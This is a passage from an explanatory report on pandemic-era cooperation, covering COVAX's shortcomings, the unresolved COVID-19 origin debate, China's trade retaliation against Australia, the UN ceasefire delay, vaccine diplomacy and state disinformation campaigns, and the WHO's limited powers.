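Médecins Sans Frontières called COVAX a "broken promise to the world" at the end of 2021. The charity accepted that hoarding and export bans had hurt COVAX, but argued that the scheme's founders should have expected them. Gavi and CEPI had in effect appointed themselves to run a worldwide scheme, and the countries that would depend on it had little say in its design. The main forum for those countries was a conference call every two months with 300 to 400 participants. When Uganda's doses failed to arrive, its government had no means of redress.

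The charity also thought that COVAX had chosen the wrong economic model. Gavi had previously used an "advance market commitment" to encourage companies to make pneumonia vaccine for poor children, by promising to top up the price. That might help when companies doubt that anyone will pay, but in 2020 every government wanted COVID-19 vaccine, so the problem was too much demand. This criticism applies better to the theory behind COVAX than to its practice. COVAX used the name for the subsidised part of the scheme but never offered such a guarantee to the whole market. It used that part mainly to raise money from donors, and placed ordinary orders with individual companies.

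Gavi has defended the design, arguing that wider consultation would have taken too long in an emergency. It blames the shortfall mostly on others. In its September statement, it listed early purchases by rich countries, export bans, slow production and delays in seeking approval from regulators. Its staff also believed they could not realistically rebuild the world's vaccine industry during a pandemic. The evaluators accept much of this defence. They doubt, for example, that COVAX had the leverage to force companies to share their technology. But they agree with the charity that the designers expected too much solidarity from rich countries and did not listen enough to poor ones.

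The rule for sharing doses was more clearly within COVAX's control. Until September 2021, COVAX allocated vaccine roughly in proportion to population, without considering what countries had obtained elsewhere. In one round it allotted Britain 270,000 doses for April to June. By the end of June, 60% of people in Britain had received a first dose. Most of the vaccine still went to poorer countries, because most of the world's people live there. But some low-income countries that had almost no vaccine got no priority over countries that had found other suppliers.

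Gavi hesitated to stop giving members equal shares because it had legal obligations to those that paid, and it did not want to penalise countries for finding vaccines elsewhere when COVAX itself was late. These reasons were understandable, but equal shares made little sense when members' other supplies were so unequal. From September, COVAX began to favour countries with low vaccination rates.

### What a better design would need

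Cooper and colleagues conclude that a future scheme should assume that rich countries will again put their own people first, concentrate on countries that cannot buy vaccines for themselves, and have money to spend before anyone knows which vaccines will work. They also recommend that funders require companies that accept research money to later sell part of their output to poorer countries at a reasonable price. Companies are more likely to agree to this while they still need the money than once they have a successful product and rich customers waiting. Purchase contracts should also oblige companies to disclose their delivery queues.

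Some of the other preparations are cheaper. Governments and companies could agree on standard terms for liability and donations before the next pandemic. Donors could set aside money for freezers and nurses' wages and release it before the first vaccine arrives. These steps would reduce the number of doses that expire in warehouses, but they would not increase the supply of vaccine.

Gavi has since put one of these ideas into practice. Its First Response Fund can provide up to $500 million at the start of an emergency, without waiting for donors to convert their pledges into cash. In September 2024 Gavi used the fund to buy 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine, about five weeks after the WHO declared an emergency. In a pandemic like COVID-19, the fund could pay for the first orders but not for a global vaccination campaign. At the average price COVAX paid in 2021, $5.79, $500 million would buy about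 86 million doses, roughly a tenth of what the subsidised countries received that year.

Gavi launched a programme in 2024 that offers manufacturers in Africa up to $1.2 billion over ten years, and governments are still negotiating benefit-sharing rules under the Pandemic Agreement. Factories in more countries would make a future scheme less vulnerable to an export halt like India's. But any country with a factory could still stop exports when its own people were dying, so a scheme would need suppliers in several regions and contracts with each of them before the emergency began.

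## Why has the dispute over the virus's origin not been settled?

China has withheld much of its early patient data and laboratory files, and without them nobody has been able to show whether people first caught the virus from an animal or through an accident connected with research. Most of the published scientific evidence supports an animal source, while some intelligence agencies favour an accident. China could share these records and still keep them, whereas a government that gives away masks or vaccine has less left for its own people.

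In a spillover, the virus would have passed from an animal to a person, either directly from bats or through another species, such as one of those sold in Wuhan. A research-related accident could have happened in a laboratory or while a scientist was collecting samples in the field. Such an accident would not require a designed virus, because laboratories also keep natural ones.

Two other ideas have much less support. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by the advisory group SAGO, found no evidence that imported frozen food brought the virus to Wuhan and no scientific reason to prefer deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

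### The market

Many of the first known patients had worked at or visited the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, which sold live wild animals as well as fish. *Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Xiao et al., 2021) lists 38 species sold in the city's markets between May 2017 and November 2019, including raccoon dogs and masked palm civets, both of which can catch the virus. SARS offers a precedent, because when it reappeared at the end of 2003, Chinese officials found the SARS virus in 14 of the 18 animals they tested at a market in Guangdong province.

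In *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, Worobey, Levy and colleagues (2022) mapped the homes of people who fell ill in December 2019. Investigators later identified 174 such cases, and about a third of those with a known history had a link to the market. The patients with no known link also lived unexpectedly close to it. By February, cases were spread across Wuhan much as its population was, as expected if the outbreak had started around the market and moved outwards.

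Another argument for an animal origin comes from the virus's family tree. The earliest genomes fall into two slightly different groups, lineages A and B. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar et al., 2022) concluded that a single jump into people was unlikely to have produced this pattern. It estimated that lineage B first infected someone around 18 November 2019 (range 23 October to 8 December) and that lineage A followed days or weeks later. Most new introductions die out, so it might have taken about eight for two to survive. Repeated jumps over a few weeks are easier to explain with a supply of infected animals than with one laboratory accident.

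Chinese scientists also swabbed the market's stalls, cages and drains after it closed. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* (Crits-Christoph et al., 2024) analyses the genetic material on those swabs. It reports DNA from raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and civets in stalls where the virus was present. The WHO group considers this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover.

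Critics have challenged each of these studies. Doctors knew about the market early on, and a link to it could help a patient meet the first case definition, so they may have missed cases elsewhere. Alwine and colleagues (2023), who favour a natural origin, concede in *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* that the set of early cases is "almost certainly incomplete". Supporters of the market hypothesis reply that nobody used a patient's address to decide who counted as a case, and that excess pneumonia deaths first appeared in the districts around the market. But an infected person could have brought the virus into the crowded market, where it then spread quickly, and a map of patients' homes would look much the same.

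Pekar's team later corrected errors in its code, which weakened the statistical support for two jumps without removing it. The team's argument also depends on which early genomes are available. If a missing sequence turned out to be a true intermediate between lineages A and B, it would suggest that one had evolved into the other in people after a single jump.

The market swabs can't show that any animal was infected. Investigators tested 457 animals in and around the market, including strays and carcasses, and every sample was negative, but the most suspected species were probably gone by then. The American virologist Jesse Bloom reanalysed the swabs in 2023 and found almost no virus in those with the most raccoon dog material. The virus's genetic material was most strongly correlated with that of fish, which do not catch it. This makes it hard to identify the source from the swabs, but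 it doesn't rule out raccoon dogs, because people had spread the virus around the market by the time the swabs were taken.

In *Was Wuhan the early epicenter of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2022), Cao, Chen and colleagues, most of them scientists at Chinese institutions, questioned whether the outbreak had begun in the city. Researchers have reported traces of the virus in samples taken in Italy, France and Brazil before the end of 2019. But a laboratory in Rotterdam could not confirm the Italian and French antibody results, and the Brazilian finding still needs an independent check. Chinese scientists found no antibodies to the virus in 43,850 samples taken from Wuhan blood donors before December 2019, which indicates that it had not been circulating widely there for long.

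### The laboratories

The Wuhan Institute of Virology probably has one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. Before the pandemic, its scientists engineered coronaviruses related to SARS, and as of January 2019 they were experimenting on such viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. These details come from ODNI (2023), a declassified report by the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The office judged that some of the institute's researchers probably failed to take adequate precautions at least some of the time.

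The virus's spike protein contains a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that helps the virus infect human cells. Other coronaviruses have similar sites, but its closest known relatives do not. Scientists have been inserting such sites into coronaviruses since 2006. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that worked with the Wuhan institute, proposed adding them to bat coronaviruses in a grant application known as DEFUSE. The application failed, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work. The WHO group thinks natural evolution readily explains the site but accepts that biology alone can't rule out that it was inserted in a laboratory.

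The weakest point of the laboratory hypothesis is that the Wuhan Institute of Virology is not known to have held SARS-CoV-2 or a direct ancestor of it before the pandemic. A direct ancestor would probably be more than 99% genetically similar to SARS-CoV-2. The closest relative the institute is known to have held, RaTG13, is 96.2% similar, and the closest known anywhere, from a bat in Laos, is 96.8% similar. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no indication that the institute possessed the virus or a close ancestor before late December 2019, and no direct evidence of an accident that could have caused the pandemic.

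Several of the institute's researchers fell mildly ill in the autumn of 2019, which many people take as a sign of a leak. Their symptoms were mostly like those of colds or allergies, and some had other confirmed illnesses. American analysts therefore concluded that the illnesses supported neither hypothesis. The institute says that all its staff later tested negative for antibodies, but no outside investigator has checked the samples.

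Each hypothesis leaves a coincidence to explain. If the virus came from a wild animal, it happened to emerge in Wuhan, a city with a major centre for research on related viruses, far from the caves where scientists had found its closest known relatives. If it came from a laboratory, the first cluster that doctors noticed happened to be at one of the few places that traded live wild animals in a city of over 11 million people.

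Many people also regard China's secrecy as evidence of a laboratory accident. How much it should count depends on how likely China was to be secretive in either case:

odds of an accident after the refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if there was an accident / chance of refusal if there was a spillover)

Suppose someone considers an accident and a spillover equally likely, and thinks China would refuse access with a probability of 95% after an accident and 80% after a spillover. A refusal would then raise the probability of an accident only from 50% to 54%. These numbers are invented, but 80% isn't unreasonable. Chinese law prohibited the sale of wildlife in such markets, so a confirmed spillover would show that officials had tolerated an illegal trade that was already notorious after SARS. Someone who thinks a spillover would have embarrassed Beijing much less should draw a stronger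 conclusion from its refusal.

### A mission on agreed terms

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, called for a search for the source of the virus. The WHO had to negotiate the terms with China, and by July they had agreed that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies and an international team would then review and build on them. The eventual mission had 17 Chinese experts and 17 from elsewhere, who wrote their report together.

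The international members were in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021, about a year after the market closed, and spent the first two weeks in quarantine. Their joint report, published in March, did not identify the source. It rated a spillover through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Yet the team had not inspected the laboratories' safety arrangements. Representatives of the virology institute had assured the team verbally that they followed proper procedures. On the day of publication, Tedros said that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that the laboratory question needed more investigation.

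The phrase "extremely unlikely" proved useful to Beijing. Al Jazeera's *CIA says ‘more likely’ COVID-19 originated from a lab* reported that in January 2025 a foreign ministry spokeswoman was still citing it and saying that it rested on field visits to the laboratories.

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase of studies, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan on 22 July, saying it showed arrogance towards science. China held that the first mission had already dealt with the laboratories and that the search should now move to other countries. Officials also cited patients' privacy as a reason for withholding some of the raw data.

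Tedros then set up SAGO, a group of 27 experts from around the world, to assess the evidence independently. It met 52 times and published its main report on 27 June 2025. It concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China refused a request for audits and suggested investigating coronavirus laboratories in other countries.

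The evidence about animals is similarly incomplete. SAGO has seen no results from the farms that supplied the market, although the 2021 mission recommended tracing the trade back to them. Chinese scientists did not release the data from the early 2020 market swabs until 2023, and SAGO learned of the release from foreign researchers. SAGO weighed the rival claims and recorded who had refused which requests, so a critic quoted by IPS (2025) was a little harsh in saying that its report added almost nothing to earlier work by independent investigators. But SAGO had no original raw data from any government.

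Politics affected SAGO too. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors. A Cuban member who did sign objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all.

### What the spies concluded

American intelligence agencies disagree even though they have had access to secret information. In 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their analysis, favoured natural exposure with "low confidence", a label for judgements that rest on thin or doubtful information. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy later did so with low confidence.

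The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was undecided until January 2025, when it also came to favour an accident, again with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The change did not result from new intelligence (Lang and Keppler, 2025, *CIA backs COVID lab leak theory*). Officials under President Biden had asked for the review, and the Trump administration released it.

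In March 2025 the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80–95%. Successive German governments had kept the estimate secret.

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four US agencies | Natural exposure | Low (2021) |
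| FBI | Research-related accident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Research-related accident | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Research-related accident | Low |
| BND (Germany), 2020 | Laboratory accident | 80–95% |

The agencies share much of the same information, so their positions should not be counted as separate votes. The German figure sounds much firmer than the American ones, but outsiders can't examine the basis for it. When the WHO asked for the underlying data, the United States did not supply them and Germany replied that its report was still being prepared. Governments other than China have therefore also kept relevant information from SAGO, although China is the most likely to have the evidence that would settle the matter.

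The US and Chinese governments' public positions are further apart than the evidence justifies. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) describes a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* explains that *Lab Leak* contains no new scientific study and repeats the main findings of a congressional committee from December 2024. One of its arguments is that all infections descend from a single jump into people, which Pekar and colleagues dispute. A Chinese government white paper of April 2025 says that China has finished its share of the search and that the virus reached the country on frozen goods from abroad. According to the WHO group, the white paper cites no new evidence for this.

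More American documents came out in June 2026, including a memo dated 17 January 2025 that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and published in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. At the memo's date, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but censors had blacked out which two and why.

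In the same month, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released documents that she said linked American-funded research to the Wuhan institute. She accused Anthony Fauci, formerly a leading government health official, of lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. Çebi Demir (2026) notes in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion.

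A memo from October 2023 suggests that the agencies were not looking very hard. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan commentary by Hart, quotes the memo's entry for the first two gaps in their knowledge: "No specific action planned." According to the memo, evidence that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative would significantly strengthen the case for a laboratory origin.

### The cost of asking

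China had good reasons to fear an inquiry. Whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, China could be blamed for millions of deaths and face demands for compensation. The US state of Missouri sued it in April 2020 and won a default judgment of about $24 billion in March 2025, although the successful claim was about hoarding protective equipment. China rejects the court's authority and is unlikely to pay, but a finding on the origin would still have encouraged more claims. No international body could force China to let investigators in.

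On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus and the early response, and said the WHO should not run it. A few days later Prime Minister Scott Morrison suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China's ambassador to Australia, Cheng Jingye, then warned in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef.

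On 12 May China suspended beef imports from four Australian abattoirs, citing problems with labels and health certificates. A week later it imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley, a trade worth about A$916 million in 2018–19. Its commerce ministry said growers had received subsidies and sold at unfairly low prices. In November China added provisional duties of 107% to 212% on wine, which had earned Australia more than A$1 billion a year, again alleging unfair pricing. Coal, timber and lobsters also faced formal or informal barriers. Australian ministers later put the exports affected at about A$20 billion a year.

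China denied that it was punishing Australia for requesting an inquiry, and the barley investigation had begun in November 2018. The two countries were already quarrelling over Australia's laws against foreign interference and its exclusion of the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. But the ambassador had given a warning, and measures on many unrelated goods quickly followed, so the official reasons are hard to accept as the whole explanation. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included the call for an inquiry.

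The dispute cost Australia less than China may have hoped. Barley growers found other buyers, and China kept buying iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because it could not easily replace the supply. Winemakers fared worse. China removed the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, after a new Australian government improved relations.

The World Health Assembly passed its resolution on 19 May 2020, the day the barley duties took effect. The European Union had led the drafting. The text did not name China or provide for anything like weapons inspectors, and China joined the consensus. Governments that wanted an inquiry could get one only if every step required Beijing's consent, and the terms agreed in July were based on that condition.

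Meanwhile the evidence was deteriorating. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* dates the start of disinfection at the Huanan market to 30 December 2019, two days before it closed. Disinfection was a sensible way to protect the public, but it also destroyed traces of the virus. China then banned most of the wildlife trade, and *COVID-19—Zoonosis or Emerging Infectious Disease?* points out that it did so before anyone could examine the industry for the virus. Testing farm animals today might help prevent another spillover, but it is unlikely to reveal how this one happened.

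Paper records and frozen samples can last for years, and the WHO group studying the virus's origin still wants to see stored samples from the autumn of 2019, the history of the animal trade and the laboratories' files. According to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Wuhan Institute of Virology keeps health records and blood samples from all its laboratory staff, and China's National Security Commission investigated the institute in early 2020. The commission has not published its findings.

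## Did rival powers work against one another during the pandemic?

Rival powers worked against one another in several documented cases. The United States and China delayed a United Nations call for ceasefires for more than three months, largely because they disagreed about whether it could mention the WHO. The US military secretly spread fear about the Chinese vaccine that the Philippines depended on, and Russian and Chinese state media disparaged Western vaccines more openly. Nobody knows how many people went unvaccinated as a result.

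A government that hoards masks has more of them for its own people, but one that frightens foreigners away from a rival's vaccine gets no extra doses and may get more infections if the virus spreads back. Its only gain is that the rival loses influence. A government that cared only about its own people's health would have no reason to do this, so proven cases are stronger evidence against the unity claim than export bans are.

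### A hundred days for a resolution

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global ceasefire so that health workers could deal with the virus. In early April he said that armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, passed a resolution on global solidarity on 2 April with 188 co-sponsors. The Security Council, which can make binding demands, did not back the ceasefire until 1 July.

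Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) describes the negotiations. France opened talks among the five permanent members, who can each veto a resolution, around the time of the appeal. The talks soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. Meanwhile, Tunisia drafted a resolution with the ten elected members, who argued over whether to call for easing economic sanctions. By mid-April France had persuaded the United States and China to call the disease COVID-19, and had won over the United States and Russia by exempting counter-terrorism operations from the ceasefire.

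President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO on 14 April, and the United States began to oppose any mention of the organisation in the draft resolution. China insisted on including it. There was precedent for this, as the Council had named the WHO in earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola, and several developing countries on the Council agreed with China. The United States offered to drop all its other changes, including language on "transparency" that seemed to be aimed at China, if the resolution did not mention the WHO.

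On 7 May France and Tunisia proposed the phrase "specialized health agencies" and said they would proceed unless a member objected. The United States objected the next day. According to DW, an American diplomat blamed China, saying it had "repeatedly blocked compromises". The Express Tribune reported that a State Department official offered two alternatives, either a resolution about the ceasefire alone or a broader one that also dealt with transparency and accountability. The first offer was reasonable, and Estonia and Germany proposed a short text of that kind, but it attracted little support.

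The Council eventually referred to the WHO only indirectly, by saying that it had "considered" the General Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which praises the WHO. Both powers accepted this, and the Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously. The resolution demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda and a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal, Fight against COVID-19* (2020). It allowed operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups on the Council's terrorist list to continue.

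A month later the resolution had achieved almost nothing. Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it when offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Many of the groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal in the spring were fighting again. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) concludes that the Council missed its chance to encourage them, but also finds strong reasons to doubt that a quick resolution would have worked. The delay may therefore have caused few deaths.

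The dispute is still revealing because agreement would have required so little of the two powers. Neither had to give up masks or doses, and neither opposed the ceasefire. According to Crisis Group, Washington wanted to blame China for the disease, while Beijing wanted to block criticism and embarrass the Americans for abandoning the WHO. Crisis Group blames Washington for the failure of the May compromise, because Chinese and American officials in New York had both been ready to accept it. Other members share some of the blame. Several wanted to force a vote in May to see whether either power would use its veto, but France and Tunisia declined.

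The Council had done much better in 2014, when it united behind the fight against Ebola in West Africa despite bitter disputes over Syria and Ukraine. The United States led that effort, China worked with it, and no great power risked being blamed for the outbreak. The UN also had peacekeepers in Liberia and aid workers in the other affected countries, so the Council had practical work to support.

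### The G7 and the "Wuhan virus"

The argument over the virus's name also divided the United States from its allies. On 25 March 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo hosted a video meeting of foreign ministers from the G7, a group of rich democracies. The American draft of a joint statement used "Wuhan Virus" throughout, according to BuzzFeed News, which saw the draft. The other ministers would not sign it, so the group issued no statement.

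American officials denied that the G7 was divided. They pointed out that its finance ministers had agreed on a text the day before, the South China Morning Post reported, although that text used the term "COVID-19". Pompeo claimed that the foreign ministers were united against Chinese "disinformation", while the Europeans stressed cooperation, according to Rappler. The dispute stopped a declaration but probably little else. The foreign ministers still agreed on a set of priorities, and Global Affairs Canada's *Readout* (2020) records that they discussed strengthening the response of the UN and the WHO.

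### Charges of hacking

The best-documented hacking charge is against Xu Zewei, a Chinese national whom Italian police arrested in Milan on 3 July 2025 at the United States' request. Italy extradited him in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research* (2026). The US Justice Department alleges that officers of China's Ministry of State Security directed him while he worked for a private company in Shanghai.

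Prosecutors say that Xu broke into a Texas university's network in February 2020 and that his handlers then told him to copy the emails of virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign* adds that the stolen mailboxes allegedly held research on vaccines, treatments and tests. Xu denies the allegations. Townhall reported that, according to his Italian lawyer, Xu told the judge he had no reason to do it and that someone might have used his account. The charges remain unproven. They also cover a later campaign against email servers that compromised more than 12,700 American organisations, a figure that is not specific to vaccine research.

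Russia was accused as well as China. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada said that a group linked to Russian intelligence had tried to steal vaccine research. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

Even if all these charges are true, the theft is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because a laboratory still has the emails a spy copies, and a stolen vaccine design could in principle protect more people. The damage would come indirectly, as scientists spent time securing their systems and became warier of foreign colleagues. The American case against Xu describes copying but no attempt to damage anyone's research.

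### Vaccine as a means of influence

Governments also competed by supplying vaccines, usually called vaccine diplomacy. The term covers commercial sales as well as gifts, and a promise of early delivery can be as valuable as either when supplies are short everywhere. In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that a Chinese vaccine would be a "global public good". But vaccines were useful in diplomacy because their owners could choose who received them, whereas no one can be excluded from a public good.

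In July 2020 Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, said in a speech that he had made "a plea" to Xi to put his country near the front of the queue for a vaccine. In the same speech he said that the Philippines would no longer challenge China's expansion in the South China Sea. Within days China's foreign minister promised priority access and called it a "new highlight in bilateral relations". These events do not show that China set a condition, though they look like an exchange. Duterte had been hostile to the United States since his election in 2016, and he said he was backing down because China had weapons and his own country did not. The Chinese vaccine Sinovac became available in the Philippines in March 2021.

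Russia had too little vaccine to meet its ambitions, so it offered other countries licences to make Sputnik V themselves. EEAS (2021), a report by the European Union's diplomatic service, describes Russia's donations of the vaccine as small and made for publicity, such as one for 1,020 people in Armenia. China was by then exporting millions of doses. Russia also put pressure on governments that looked elsewhere for vaccines. Pro-Kremlin outlets accused Ukraine's government of "genocide" for refusing to buy Sputnik V, and criticised Georgia for relying on COVAX.

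India's vaccine exports won it goodwill until it halted them. A senior American officer later admitted to Reuters that the United States had not shared vaccine well with its partners. The largest American offer, the Pfizer doses for COVAX, came only in June 2021, when China had already been supplying poorer countries for months. A wish to catch up may well have helped persuade Washington, but it may also have acted because most Americans who wanted a vaccine could already get one.

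This competition increased the total vaccine supply only if it led manufacturers to produce doses they would not have made otherwise. Sinovac was the main vaccine in the Philippines for about a year, until American vaccines became widely available in early 2022, and Uzbekistan distributed tens of millions of Chinese doses. The rivalry probably benefited people in both countries. But getting doses to Filipinos sooner meant a longer wait for people elsewhere, unless the rivalry also led China to make more vaccine, and Chinese manufacturers already had ordinary commercial reasons to do that. Licences to produce Sputnik V abroad are more likely to have added to the supply, since they could bring new factories into use.

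Rivalry could also discourage people from taking the vaccines it brought. Suppose China sends a country 10 million courses to win influence, and a rival's propaganda persuades 2 million of the people who would have taken them to refuse. If the country would otherwise have had no vaccine, 8 million people are still better off. If the courses would otherwise have gone to another country that wanted them, the rivalry has reduced vaccinations worldwide by 2 million, unless officials find other people to take the unused courses before they expire.

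### The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac

The American campaign is the clearest case of a government working against a rival's vaccine. From spring 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. The campaign began in the Philippines and later targeted Central Asia and the Middle East. Reuters exposed it in June 2024, in an investigation that Interaksyon also published as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

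Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, when Chinese vaccines were still in trials, so the people behind them can't have been responding to evidence about how well the vaccines worked. Sinovac's vaccine later proved less effective than Pfizer's and Moderna's, but the WHO approved it. For Muslim audiences, the U.S. military spread the claim that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and that Islam might therefore forbid it. Sinovac said it contained no pork products, and many religious authorities held that Muslims could take even a vaccine that did, in order to save lives.

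The people responsible for the campaign knew it was not a health measure. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one senior officer told Reuters. They also felt provoked, because Chinese officials had suggested in March 2020, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan. When Reuters asked about the campaign, a Pentagon spokeswoman cited China's disinformation. But the posts put Filipinos at risk rather than Chinese officials.

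At least six senior American diplomats objected to the Pentagon's anti-vaccine campaign, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass them. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had spotted the campaign's accounts, and complained to President Biden's staff soon after he took office. By the spring of 2021 the White House had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages, although some posts continued through April.

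The Pentagon has admitted part of this. In a document that Reuters reviewed, it told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy and had "made some missteps", according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). It said that messages about the vaccines and the virus's origin had stopped in August 2021. A spokesman said, however, that an initial review had found the military not responsible for the "troubling" Philippine posts that Reuters quoted, and he would not say whether contractors had written them. It is therefore well established that the campaign existed, but still disputed who wrote particular posts.

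### Russian and Chinese attacks on Western vaccines

Russia and China mostly worked against their rivals in the open. EU diplomats found that between December 2020 and April 2021 both countries' state media played up reports of deaths after Pfizer vaccinations in Norway and Spain, and omitted context that would have made them less alarming. Pro-Kremlin outlets also accused the European Medicines Agency of delaying its review of Sputnik V for political reasons. Chinese outlets cast doubt on mRNA vaccines, the type made by Pfizer and Moderna, and compared them with China's more traditional ones. Russian state media hardly mentioned Chinese vaccines, so the two countries didn't help each other much.

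The EU was itself a target of this coverage, and its diplomats describe their report on it as a snapshot. Some of the coverage began with real problems, such as the rare blood clots associated with AstraZeneca's vaccine. Reporting such problems is journalism, and harsh reporting is harder to distinguish from a campaign than fake Filipino accounts are. The Chinese mission to the EU called the EU report itself disinformation, and the managers of Sputnik V's Twitter account said their vaccine was the one under attack, according to *EU report accuses Russia, China of sowing mistrust in Western vaccines*.

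There were covert efforts as well. According to RFE/RL, the US State Department said in March 2021 that four websites disparaging the Pfizer vaccine were linked to Russian intelligence, an accusation the Kremlin called "absurd". President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had never taken part in such campaigns. VOA's *Did Russia Spread Dirt on a U.S. Coronavirus Vaccine?* rates his denial false, but VOA belongs to the American government, so its verdict is not independent.

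Another campaign shows how hard it can be to prove that a state was involved. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts connected with Fazze, a marketing company that operated mainly from Russia. In late 2020 the accounts spread the claim in India and Latin America that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. In May 2021 they targeted Pfizer's vaccine, and Fazze tried to pay influencers to join in, until some of them exposed it. Facebook could not establish who had hired Fazze, and the client could have been the Russian state or a private one.

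### What happened to vaccination

The Fazze campaign probably changed very little. Most of its Instagram posts received no likes, and together they received about 1,000. One of its petitions got about 550 signatures.

The effect of the American campaign is much less certain. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them, but Reuters could not tell how many people saw the posts or acted on them. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters on the story, told Democracy Now! that nobody could measure the impact. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. But vaccine was scarce in much of the developing world that spring, and Filipinos had other reasons for mistrust. A dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had caused a scandal, and many people were already suspicious of China because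 of disputes in the South China Sea.

Evidence from Pakistan suggests that the danger was real. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination drive in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to attack vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?*, by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, compares children born at different times in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support, so the drop was greatest where people were readiest to believe the Taliban. However, the Pakistani story was true and a powerful local movement repeated it, so it should have been far more persuasive than anonymous posts about pork.

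Pakistanis also turned against polio vaccination, which had no connection with the CIA's ruse. Distrust of Sinovac could have spread in the same way to the American vaccines that reached the Philippines later. Some public health experts told Reuters they feared this, and so did Biden administration officials, who wanted people in developing countries to accept any vaccine they could get.

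## What could the WHO do, and what has been reformed since?

The WHO can advise governments, bring them together, publish information and declare an emergency, but it cannot compel them to act. This includes the United States and China, which spent a hundred days arguing over whether the Security Council could mention the WHO. The WHO cannot send staff into a country that refuses them, and the recommendations that accompany an emergency declaration are not binding. In January 2020 it advised against travel and trade restrictions, but most governments imposed them anyway.

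The one penalty in the WHO's constitution is in Article 7, which lets the World Health Assembly take away the vote of a member that falls behind on its dues. A government that conceals an outbreak faces no comparable penalty. Nine countries, including Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, had no vote because of unpaid dues when the Assembly opened in May 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026).

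### Dues and gifts

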